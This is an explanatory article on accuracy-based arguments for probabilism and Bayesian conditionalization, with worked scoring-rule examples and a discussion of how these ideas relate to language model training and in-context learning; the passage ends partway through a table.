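# Accuracy Arguments for Bayesian Updating, and Whether Language Models Should and Do Update That Way

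## Degrees of belief, scoring rules and language models

Philosophers who work on epistemic utility theory judge beliefs by their accuracy and try to derive rules of rational belief from that standard. Much of the theory concerns degrees of belief, or credences. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a person is in a proposition, so someone who is 80% sure of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The theory's two best-known conclusions are that a person's credences should obey the axioms of probability, and that a person who learns something new should revise them by conditionalization, the procedure behind Bayes' rule.

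Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also assign probabilities, one to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train them with a penalty that statisticians also use to grade forecasts. It is therefore natural to ask how far the philosophers' arguments, written with people in mind, apply to these models.

### Credences and conditionalization

Suppose a technician wonders whether a machine is faulty (call this H) and whether its warning light is on (call this E). Four possibilities cover every case, and before looking at the light the technician has these credences in them:

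| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Machine faulty | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Machine sound | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Under the axioms of probability, no credence is negative, a proposition that must be true gets credence 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B when A and B cannot both be true. The technician's credences satisfy the axioms. They add up to 1, and the credence that the machine is faulty is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent, and probabilism is the norm that a person's credences at any one time should be coherent. A person with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation violates this norm, because they should sum to 1.

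The conditional credence in H given E is the credence that both are true divided by the credence in E, if the credence in E is above zero. For the technician this is 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3. Swapping the two propositions can change the value greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a randomly chosen American who was alive on January 1, 2000. The probability that this person died during the year, given that they were 75 or older, was about 0.08, while the probability that they were 75 or older, given that they died during the year, was 0.57.

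Conditionalization is the norm that when a person learns E and nothing more, their new credence in any proposition X should equal their old credence in X given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this change into steps. Suppose the technician sees that the light is on. The credences in the two possibilities where it is off drop to zero. The other two possibilities had credences of 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to 0.6, so the technician divides each by 0.6 and gets 2/3 and 1/3. This keeps their ratio at two to one. That seems right, since the light is on in both possibilities and seeing it is no evidence for one over the other.

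In practice people more often know how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence than how credible each combination is. Bayes' theorem gets the same answer from that information. The technician starts with a credence of 0.5 in a fault, and thinks the light has a probability of 0.8 of being on if the machine is faulty and 0.4 if it is sound:

P(H given E) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

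The credence before the evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, in this case 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. Conditionalizing on E multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so the technician's odds go from 1 to 2. Equivalently, it adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the log odds. On a base-2 scale, evidence with a ratio of 2 to 1 always adds one bit (Arbital, *Bayes' rule*).

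The log-odds form separates the evidence from the prior. A colleague who began with a credence of 0.1 in a fault would also gain one bit from the light, and would end at 2/11, or about 0.18. Both people have conditionalized correctly, but they still disagree. Subjective Bayesians think coherence is the only constraint on the prior, while objective Bayesians also require some form of freedom from bias, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise.

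### Scoring rules

Accuracy arguments require a way to measure accuracy. A scoring rule assigns a credence a penalty that depends on whether the proposition is true, with lower penalties for greater accuracy. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed the better-behaved rules into both a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology and a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

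The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between credences and truth values, where a true proposition has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0. A forecaster with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain gets 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the same forecaster gets about 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry.

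A third candidate, the unsquared absolute difference between credence and truth value, is not strictly proper, though it looks just as reasonable. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person with coherent credences always expects those credences, and no others, to score best. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that under such a rule, a forecaster who believes in a certain distribution gets a better expected score by announcing it than by announcing any other.

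Take a person whose credence in rain is 0.7 and who considers adopting some credence x in its place. By this person's own lights there is a 0.7 chance that the penalty will be the one for a true proposition and a 0.3 chance that it will be the one for a false proposition. For the squared difference the expected penalty is

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest when x is exactly 0.7. (Counting the credence in no rain as well, as the full Brier score does, merely doubles the figure if the two credences sum to 1.) For log loss the expected penalty is −0.7 ln x − 0.3 ln(1 − x). Its slope is −0.7/x + 0.3/(1 − x), which is negative below 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above it, so the minimum is again at 0.7 and nowhere else. Replacing 0.7 with any other credence p strictly between 0 and 1 changes nothing in either calculation except the location of the minimum, which moves to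 p. At credences of 0 and 1 the best choice is plainly to stay put.

If the penalty is the absolute difference, a person who is 70% confident of rain expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, or 0.7 − 0.4x. This keeps falling until x = 1, so the person expects to score better by being certain of rain.

| Credence adopted | Expected squared difference | Expected log loss | Expected absolute difference |
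|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The absolute difference can even favor incoherent credences over coherent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* considers three propositions, exactly one of which is true. Someone with credence 1/3 in each gets a total penalty of 4/3, whichever one is true. Someone with credence 0 in all three has ruled out every possibility, yet always gets a lower penalty of 1.

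Log loss depends only on the probability assigned to what happened, so a person with credence 1 in rain and also credence 1 in no rain would always have a loss of 0. Log loss in this form is strictly proper only when comparing coherent credences. This does not matter for a language model's predictions of the next piece of text, because the last step of the computation forces those probabilities to sum to 1. But anyone arguing that credences should be coherent has to use a rule that also penalizes high credence in falsehoods.

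### From accuracy to norms of belief

An epistemic utility argument uses a mathematical theorem to derive a norm of belief from a measure of accuracy and a principle of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) introduces the pattern with an example that doesn't involve credences. Someone believes both that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and that she wrote fewer than four. Suppose a true belief earns one point and a false belief loses two. At most one of these beliefs is true, so the pair scores −1 at best and −4 at worst, while suspending judgment on both scores 0. If it is irrational to choose an option when another is better in every possible state of the world, then one should not believe two propositions that cannot both be true.

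The arguments about credences have the same structure. With a continuous and strictly proper scoring rule, the same principle of choice leads to probabilism, because every incoherent set of credences is less accurate than some coherent set whatever happens. If the principle is instead to choose the plan for responding to evidence that has the best expected accuracy, the result is a version of conditionalization. Critics accept the proven theorems but dispute the measure of accuracy or the principle of choice. The example of the absolute difference shows how much the conclusions depend on the measure.

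Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed an older argument for probabilism, based on betting, in the 1920s and 1930s. Paul Teller and David Lewis later extended it to conditionalization. If credences fix the prices at which bets are acceptable, the earlier person with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and exactly one of them will pay out, so the person is certain to lose $5. A set of bets like this, each fair by the person's own credences but together guaranteeing a loss, is called a Dutch book. One can be made against any incoherent set of credences. The argument has well-known weak points. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, a person can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who took the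 other side of each bet would give the incoherent person a guaranteed gain. Even where the argument works, it seems to give a practical reason for coherence, which is to avoid losing money. According to an accuracy argument, incoherent credences are further from the truth than they had to be. This argument needs no bookmaker or link between belief and betting, but its defenders must justify a particular way of measuring distance from the truth.

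### How language models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The computation depends on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. Models have from millions to more than a trillion weights, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

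Pretraining begins with random weights and a very large collection of text, often trillions of tokens. The model predicts each token from those before it, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. If it gave "Paris" only 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The procedure then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as maximizing the sum of log P(xₜ given x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This is the same as minimizing total log loss, so pretraining uses a strictly proper score, although it scores predictions about text.

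A pretrained model continues text but is not yet much use as an assistant. The training that follows, called post-training, usually starts with fine-tuning on curated dialogues, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as a user asking something and an assistant answering well. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a smaller and different body of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. This stage no longer targets accurate probabilities, so its effect on the model's predictions is a separate question from the effect of log loss.

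Pretraining and post-training both change a model's weights. A model's predictions can also change while its weights stay fixed, because the predictions also depend on the prompt, the text the model is given. This is called in-context learning. For example, after a few pairs of English words and their French translations, a model can translate a new word without further training. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) credits work on GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, with the first systematic demonstration of in-context learning. Some researchers reserve the term for learning from worked examples, while *Nested Learning* (2025) uses it for any adaptation to a given context. The broader use is more convenient when the context contains a piece of evidence or somebody's opinion.

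Either a change in a model's weights or a prompt could be the counterpart of a person learning something. A change in the weights lasts, and it affects the model's answers to everyone who later uses that version. A prompt has an effect only while its text remains in the model's context. The prompt is the closer match to conditionalization, because it adds a definite piece of information and one can compare the model's probabilities with and without it.

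In a thin sense, language models automatically update by conditioning. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a text gives a probability for the whole text, and relative to those probabilities, predicting what follows a prompt is conditioning on the prompt. But these are probabilities of strings of tokens. Suppose a prompt describes the technician's machine, gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and reports that the light is on. Next-token prediction does not ensure that the model will put the probability of a fault at 2/3, or that its answers to related questions will be consistent with each other.

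Whether language models should revise their credences by conditionalization depends on whether the accuracy arguments are sound and whether their assumptions hold for a trained network as well as for a person. Experiments can test whether models do update this way, once researchers agree on how to get a number out of a model and treat it as the model's credence.

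## Why incoherent degrees of belief lose accuracy whatever happens

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition X and 0.6 in its negation. These credences are incoherent because they sum to 1.2 rather than 1. If X is true, the Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² for the credence in X plus 0.6² for the credence in not-X, or 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If X is false, the two terms swap and the total is still 0.52. A credence of 0.5 in each would give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, which is more accurate because lower Brier scores are better. The person can work this out without knowing anything about X.

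One set of credences strongly dominates another if its penalty is lower in every possible state of the world. It weakly dominates the other if its penalty is never higher and is lower in at least one state. In the example, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 strongly dominate credences of 0.6 and 0.6. The accuracy argument for probabilism relies on a theorem that extends this result to every incoherent set of credences and to a wide class of scoring rules.

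### The argument and its history

The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has three premises:

1. Any legitimate measure of inaccuracy is continuous and strictly proper.
2. It is irrational to hold a set of credences if another set strongly dominates it and nothing even weakly dominates that other set.
3. Under any continuous and strictly proper score, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that strongly dominates it, and no set of credences even weakly dominates a coherent one.

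It follows that incoherent credences are irrational, a thesis called probabilism. The third premise is the theorem, which compares credences in the same finite set of propositions. A score is continuous if the penalty never jumps when the credences change gradually.

In *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, Kelley (2023) calls the second premise Undominated Dominance, a name taken from Richard Pettigrew's 2016 book on accuracy. A simpler principle that forbade every dominated choice would be too strong. Suppose someone can name any whole number and receive that many dollars. A larger number would always have paid more, so every choice is dominated, yet it seems wrong to call every choice irrational. The second half of the theorem shows that credences are different, because nothing dominates the coherent ones.

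The mathematics comes from work on betting by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. They imagined a miser who receives a dollar, announces a number for each of several propositions, and then pays back a penalty that depends on a quadratic score. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of numbers, some coherent set has a smaller penalty whatever happens. Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) replaced money with accuracy. De Finetti and Savage could choose any scoring rule, because a miser wants to keep the dollar under all of them, but a person who cares about accuracy has a reason to minimize a penalty only if it measures inaccuracy.

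Joyce therefore laid down six conditions on a measure of inaccuracy and proved that, under any measure that meets them, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by a coherent one. Some of the conditions are hard to dispute, such as the condition that moving one credence closer to the truth while leaving the others alone must lower inaccuracy. A more controversial condition is that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either. Joyce defended it on the grounds that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue", meaning that if a change in one's credences doesn't improve accuracy, making the same change again shouldn't improve it either.

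Maher replied in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Joyce's reason for one of them shows at most that the halfway set is no more inaccurate than the other two. Maher found measures that satisfy this weaker condition and all the others, but for which the dominance argument fails.

Later proofs start from strict propriety instead. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd et al., 2007) proves the theorem for scores that are also additive, meaning the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each credence. *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (Pettigrew, 2022) tries to remove this assumption, because accuracy might also depend on how a person's credences fit together. *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* (Nielsen, 2022) identifies mistakes in Pettigrew's proof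 and gives a correct one, so the theorem does hold without additivity. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) shows that conditions weaker than continuity are enough.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof is easiest to see with the Brier score and two propositions, X and not-X. Each pair of credences is a point in a square, with the credence in X on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-X on the vertical axis. The ideal credences are at the corner (1, 0) if X is true and at (0, 1) if X is false. The coherent credences lie on the straight line between these corners, where the two credences sum to 1. The Brier score is the squared distance from a point to the ideal corner.

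An incoherent point lies off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both corners. Joyce's example is a person with credences of 0.6 in X and 0.2 in not-X. The penalty is 0.20 if X is true and 1.00 if X is false. The nearest point on the line is (0.7, 0.3), where the penalties fall to 0.18 and 0.98.

With more propositions, the square becomes a space with one dimension per proposition. Each possible state of the world is a point whose coordinates are the propositions' truth values, 0 or 1. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. It contains exactly the coherent credences, because a coherent credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the states where it is true. This sum equals the average of the proposition's truth values across all states, weighted by the credence in each state.

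Now let c be an incoherent point, p the point of the hull nearest to c, and v the point for any possible state. The angle at p between the directions to c and to v cannot be smaller than a right angle. If it were, a short step from p toward v would stay inside the hull and end up closer to c, so p would not be the nearest point. Pythagoras' theorem, extended to angles of 90 degrees or more, then gives

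|c − v|² ≥ |c − p|² + |p − v|²

The left side is the penalty for c in state v, and the last term is the penalty for p. So in every state, p's penalty is lower than c's by at least the squared distance between c and p. In the opening example, the three terms are 0.52, 0.02 and 0.50.

For other additive, continuous and strictly proper scores, a quantity known as a Bregman divergence replaces the squared distance. Take a bowl-shaped curve φ and draw its tangent at the credence x. The penalty is the height of the curve above the tangent at the truth value v:

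φ(v) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(v − x)

If φ(x) is x², this is the squared difference. If φ(x) is x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), it is −ln x for a true proposition and −ln(1 − x) for a false one, which is a form of log loss that also penalizes high credence in falsehoods. Under this second measure, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 get a total penalty of about 1.43 in either state, while 0.5 and 0.5 get about 1.39. The inequality above still holds when divergences replace squared distances, so the rest of the proof is the same.

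The proof that nothing weakly dominates a coherent set of credences p is shorter. Suppose some other set had a penalty no higher than p's in every state. Its average penalty, weighted by the credences in p, would also be no higher than p's. But strict propriety implies that every other set has a higher average penalty than p under that weighting, so no such set can exist.

The restriction to finitely many propositions matters because some infinite collections have no strictly proper score. Kelley explains that there can be more coherent sets of credences than ways to assign penalties to states, so two of those sets must receive the same penalty in every state. Nielsen has proved a version of the result for infinite collections by weakening the conditions on the score. Kelley instead applies the finite argument to the limited set of propositions relevant to a particular question.

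### Why scores should be strictly proper

The argument can fail if the inaccuracy measure is not strictly proper. If inaccuracy is measured by absolute difference, incoherent credences can even dominate coherent ones, as the earlier example of three propositions showed. Defenders of the argument therefore need to justify excluding such measures without assuming probabilism.

In 2009 Joyce argued that no legitimate score allows a coherent set of credences to be weakly dominated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the steps. Any coherent set of credences could match the objective chances in some world. If someone learned that these were the chances, and nothing more, the only rational response would be to adopt those credences. But if another set weakly dominated them, adopting that set would also be rational, which is a contradiction. Similar reasoning supports strict propriety.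 If a person with uniquely rational credences expected another set to score just as well, switching to it would be rational, so the original credences would not be uniquely rational.

Alan Hájek denies that every coherent set of credences could match the chances. People have credences about ethics, mathematics and the chances themselves, and it is not obvious that propositions of these kinds have chances. Pettigrew has defended Joyce on this point. The argument may also justify too much. If a mischievous god convinced someone that a certain incoherent set of credences was the only rational response to the evidence, the same steps would lead to the conclusion that nothing could dominate that set either. The natural reply, that incoherent credences are never the rational response, assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

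Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, defends strict propriety by appealing to the practical value of credences, using a theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish. A simple case shows how this works. A ticket pays $1 if X is true, and its price t could be anything from $0 to $1. A person with credence x in X buys the ticket if it costs less than x. If X is true, the person misses a gain of 1 − t whenever the price is above x. If X is false, the person loses t whenever the price is below x. With all prices equally likely, the average shortfall is

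X true: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − x)²/2

X false: ∫₀ˣ t dt = x²/2

which is half the squared difference between credence and truth value. If some prices are more likely than others, the result is a different strictly proper score, as long as no range of prices is impossible. On this view, the right score for a person depends on the decisions that the person expects to face.

This explains why a practical person would use a strictly proper score, but it offers limited help to an accuracy argument for probabilism. Joyce wanted an argument that did not depend on practical success. Levinstein also assumes that a practically rational person is coherent, because incoherent people are open to Dutch books.

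Norton, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, argues that the choice of score already contains the conclusion. Norton replaces the exponent 2 in the Brier score with other numbers. Suppose exactly one of three propositions is true, and a person has the same credence x in each. With exponent n the penalty is (1 − x)ⁿ + 2xⁿ, whichever one is true. The credence that minimizes it depends on the exponent:

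| Exponent | Best equal credence in each | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.24 |

With an exponent of 3, credences of 0.41 get a penalty of about 0.34 in every state, while the coherent credences of 1/3 get 0.37. Even an exponent of 2.01 or 1.99 undoes the result, although the best credences are then very close to coherent. With more propositions and a larger exponent, the best credences can be far from coherent. For 28 propositions and an exponent of 4, the best equal credence is 1/4, so the credences sum to 7 rather than 1. Norton sees nothing in the idea of accuracy alone that favors an exponent of 2. Strict propriety excludes the other exponents, but only because it requires a score to favor people who are already coherent.

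Every valid argument has premises at least as strong as its conclusion, so this cannot be a fault in itself. The important question is whether someone not already committed to probabilism has a reason to accept strict propriety. They may well agree that coherent credences are sometimes rational, and that people who hold them should not expect to gain accuracy by switching to different credences without new evidence.

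In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss describes a way to calculate something like an expected value from certain incoherent credences. Pruss replies that if this person thinks those credences are rational, they should want the same protection for them, so that people who hold them don't expect to do better by switching. But by the theorem, some coherent alternative has a lower penalty in every state, and anyone with sensible preferences would prefer it. This person must therefore reject one of the conditions on the score, and Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments give probabilism some support, but not very much. The argument is stronger against people who are incoherent by oversight than against someone with a worked-out alternative to probability.

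### Objections to the dominance principle

Even with an agreed class of scores, it may be unclear which credences an incoherent person should adopt, a problem Aaron Bronfman raised in unpublished work. Take credences of 0.7 in X and 0.6 in not-X. Under the Brier score, the coherent credences that dominate them have a credence in X between about 0.53 and 0.57. If the score counts the squared error for X nine times as heavily as the error for not-X, the range is about 0.66 to 0.68. With the weights reversed, it is about 0.42 to 0.44. All three scores are continuous and strictly proper, though it may be odd to give a proposition more weight than its negation. No coherent alternative dominates on all three, so a person who does not know which score is right cannot make a change that is sure to be an improvement, and might reasonably keep their current credences.

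One reply is to settle on a single score, either because it expresses the person's own values or because it is the correct measure for everyone. The usual candidate for a universal measure is the Brier score. Levinstein would choose the score based on the decisions the person expects to face, but also doubts that the objection succeeds. Even a person who cannot choose between the scores knows that, on each one, some alternative was certain to do better. That still seems to be a defect in the credences, although knowing this doesn't show the person how to fix them.

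Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson use the same numbers to argue that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose a person knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. If the credence in heads stays the same, lowering the credence in tails improves accuracy if the coin lands heads but reduces it if the coin lands tails, and raising that credence does the reverse. So under the Brier score, the person can guarantee an improvement only by giving up a credence that fits the evidence.

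Both Joyce and Pettigrew have answered this objection. In *Accuracy and Evidence*, Pettigrew (2013) considers four ways to make precise the goal of matching one's evidence, one of which treats it as a constraint on the choice of credences. Pettigrew has also given an accuracy argument for matching known chances, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This argument compares expected penalties under each possible assignment of chances, whereas the original compares penalties in each possible state.

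In the coin example, the known chance of heads is 0.7, so the chance of tails is 0.3. By those chances, the expected Brier score of the person's credences is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.51. Credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails have a better expected score, 0.42. These credences would score worse than the person's if the coin landed tails, so they don't dominate the person's credences. Recommending them on the basis of expected score requires another premise, that people should defer to known chances. Christopher Meacham has questioned whether the different principles of choice in these accuracy arguments are compatible.

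Hilary Greaves, Michael Caie and others have described cases in which a person's credences affect what is true. Suppose a mind reader makes X true if a person has credences of exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X. With any other credences, the mind reader makes X false if the credence in X is above 0.5 and true otherwise. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 dominate 0.8 and 0.1, with penalties of 0.045 against 0.05 if X is true and 1.445 against 1.45 if it is false. But if the person switches to them, the mind reader makes X false, and the penalty rises from 0.05 to 1.445. The dominance comparison assumes that changing credences doesn't change whether X is true, and here it does.

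Joyce and Pettigrew accept that Undominated Dominance applies only when credences do not influence the facts. For other cases they use forms of causal decision theory, and they agree that it rules out every credence here as irrational except 0.8 and 0.1. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein keep the principle for all credences. They think it is right to hold the world fixed when judging credences, because credences are supposed to fit the world as it is, whereas actions are supposed to change the world to fit one's aims. Caie and Selim Berker think that cases where credences influence the facts defeat the accuracy argument.

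Carr argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that keeping the principle makes it harder to justify. In Carr's example, a yoga teacher tells a student that the chance of managing a handstand will equal the student's credence in managing it. A credence of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a credence of 0 or 1 is sure to be perfectly accurate. A rule to adopt whichever credence leads to the greatest accuracy would therefore require the student to become certain of success or certain of failure, with no evidence for either. Carr prefers a rule that avoids this result by holding the world fixed. But that rule no longer tells people to do what will make their beliefs accurate, so the idea that belief aims at truth cannot justify it. Joyce and Pettigrew's restriction is enough to protect probabilism for most everyday propositions, which do not depend on anyone's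 credence in them. Carr's objection still applies to these cases, because it challenges the explanation of why the dominance rule has any authority.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of coherent credences to another. No other credences dominate 0.99 in X and 0.01 in not-X, however little evidence there is for X. The technician who began with a credence of 0.5 that the machine was faulty and the colleague who began with 0.1 could both be coherent.

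For each incoherent set of credences, the theorem guarantees that some coherent set is more accurate in every state, but other coherent sets can be less accurate. If X is false, for example, coherent credences of 0.9 in X and 0.1 in not-X have a Brier score of 1.62, much worse than the 0.52 for incoherent credences of 0.6 in each.

This dominance argument also applies only to credences at a single time. A person could have coherent credences on Monday and very different but still coherent ones on Tuesday, with no evidence to explain the change. An argument for conditionalization must compare plans for responding to evidence, either by their expected accuracy or by applying dominance to a person's credences and plan together.

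## Why planning to conditionalize maximizes expected accuracy

Before looking at the warning light, the technician from the earlier example has a credence of 0.5 that the machine is faulty and can plan how to respond to the light. One plan is to adopt the matching conditional credence, which is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 if the light is on and 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 if it is off. The technician could also plan to overreact to a lit light by moving to 0.9, or to stay at 0.5 whatever the light shows.

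Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that the plan to conditionalize has the highest expected accuracy, as judged by a person's present credences. Their result compares plans before the evidence arrives, so a rule about what to believe afterwards needs further argument.

### The theorem

An updating plan assigns a set of credences to each piece of evidence a person might receive. The theorem assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each possible state of the world, and that the person will learn only which one is true. The technician's partition has two cells, "light on" and "light off". Evidence that is uncertain, false or not from a partition raises separate problems. A plan's penalty in a given state is the penalty for the credences it assigns to the evidence the person would receive in that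 state.

Let c be the person's coherent prior, let E₁, …, Eₙ be the cells of the partition, and let Rᵢ be the credences that a plan tells the person to adopt after learning Eᵢ. The proof has four steps.

1. The plan's expected penalty is the sum, over all states s, of c(s) times the penalty in s. Group the states by the cell they belong to.
2. For a state s in a cell Eᵢ with credence above zero, c(s) equals c(Eᵢ) × c(s given Eᵢ). The cell therefore contributes c(Eᵢ) times the sum of c(s given Eᵢ) × penalty of Rᵢ in s.
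3. That sum is the expected penalty of Rᵢ, calculated with the conditional credences given Eᵢ. These are themselves coherent, so under a strictly proper score the sum is lowest when Rᵢ is identical to them, and higher for any other choice.
4. The choice for one cell has no effect on the others, so the best plan has the best credences in each cell. A cell with zero credence contributes nothing, whatever the plan assigns to it.

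A plan therefore has the lowest expected penalty if and only if it conditionalizes on every cell to which the person gives nonzero credence.

*Accurate Updating* (Schultheis 2025) describes an omniscient rule, which assigns credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. This rule is more accurate than conditionalizing in every state where conditionalizing leaves anything uncertain, but nobody can follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts a plan as available only if it assigns the same credences in any two states where the evidence is the same. The light can be on whether or not the machine is faulty, so the technician cannot plan to be certain of a fault when there is one and certain of no fault when there isn't.

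The proof depends mainly on strict propriety. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, objected to a weaker condition that Greaves and Wallace used, under which a person who has conditionalized never expects another way of updating to have done better. They thought assuming this condition might beg the question, because conditionalizing could be rational for some reason other than accuracy. Strict propriety implies the weaker condition, so the argument is only as strong as the independent case for strictly proper scores.

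### What departures from the plan cost

For the technician's credence in a fault, the squared penalty of the conditionalizing plan has an expected value of

light on: 0.4 × (1/3)² + 0.2 × (2/3)² = 0.133

light off: 0.1 × (3/4)² + 0.3 × (1/4)² = 0.075

which adds up to 0.208. The other plans do worse, both on this measure and on log loss:

| Plan | Credence if on | Credence if off | Expected squared penalty | Expected log loss |
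|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0.208 | 0.607 |
| Over-update when on | 0.9 | 1/4 | 0.241 | 0.728 |
| Never update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

A simple identity explains the squared penalties. Let q be the conditional credence given some evidence E, and let x be the credence that the plan assigns to E. By the calculation used earlier to show that the squared difference is strictly proper,

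q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the plan, so departing from the conditional credence adds the square of the departure, multiplied by the credence that E will be the evidence. Over-updating adds 0.6 × (0.9 − 2/3)², or 0.033. Never updating adds 0.6 × (1/6)² + 0.4 × (1/4)², or 0.042.

Here over-updating is still better than ignoring the evidence, but only because the over-updating plan responds correctly when the light is off. When the light is on, 0.9 is further from 2/3 than 0.5 is. A plan to move to 0.9 when the light is on and stay at 0.5 when it is off has an expected penalty of 0.266, which is worse than never updating. Conditionalizing has the lowest expected penalty under every strictly proper score, but the ranking of the faulty plans depends on the score. Under log loss, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, the over-updating plan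 in the table is worse than never updating.

The same identity implies that, by the technician's own credences, looking at the light and then conditionalizing lowers the expected penalty by 0.042 compared with not looking. This is an instance of a general result, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and adapted from I. J. Good's work on the practical value of information. If gathering evidence costs nothing and has some chance of changing a person's credences, the person should expect it to improve their accuracy.

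Peter Brown had already proved a practical version of the theorem in 1976, which judges a plan by how useful its resulting choices are. *Bayesian epistemology III* (Pettigrew 2012) sets the two proofs side by side, and they are almost identical. Suppose that after looking at the light, the technician can pay $0.80 for a ticket that is worth $1 if the machine is faulty. A conditionalizer would decline, but the over-updater would buy it whenever the light was on. According to the prior, the over-updater's plan has an expected loss of 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.67), or about $0.08. Brown showed that conditionalizing has the highest expected utility whatever the options, and that for any other plan, there are some options for which conditionalizing is strictly better.

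Both proofs assume that people should maximize expected value by their own credences. In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) ask why people should evaluate plans by their priors. If the reason is that the evidence uniquely supports the prior, the argument applies only to people whose priors have such support. If the reason is just that the prior is the person's own, planning differently is a bad bet by that person's own credences, but it is not inconsistent and may turn out well. Some decision theorists also reject maximizing expected value because they think it can be rational to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that under Lara Buchak's theory, which allows this extra weight, the corresponding argument favors a plan other than conditionalizing.

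### Scoring the prior and the plan together

Pettigrew and Briggs use dominance instead. They add the penalty for a person's prior to the penalty for the plan and look for a combination that does better in every state. To see how this works, take just three of the technician's numbers: the prior credence of 0.6 that the light is on, the prior credence of 0.4 that the light is on and the machine is faulty, and the planned credence of 0.9 in a fault if the light is on. The last number counts only if the light is on, since otherwise the technician never adopts it. Now compare these with credences of 0.55 and 0.462 and a planned credence of 0.84, which is 0.462/0.55:

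| State | Technician's total penalty | Alternative's total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Light on, machine faulty | 0.530 | 0.518 |
| Light on, machine sound | 1.130 | 1.122 |
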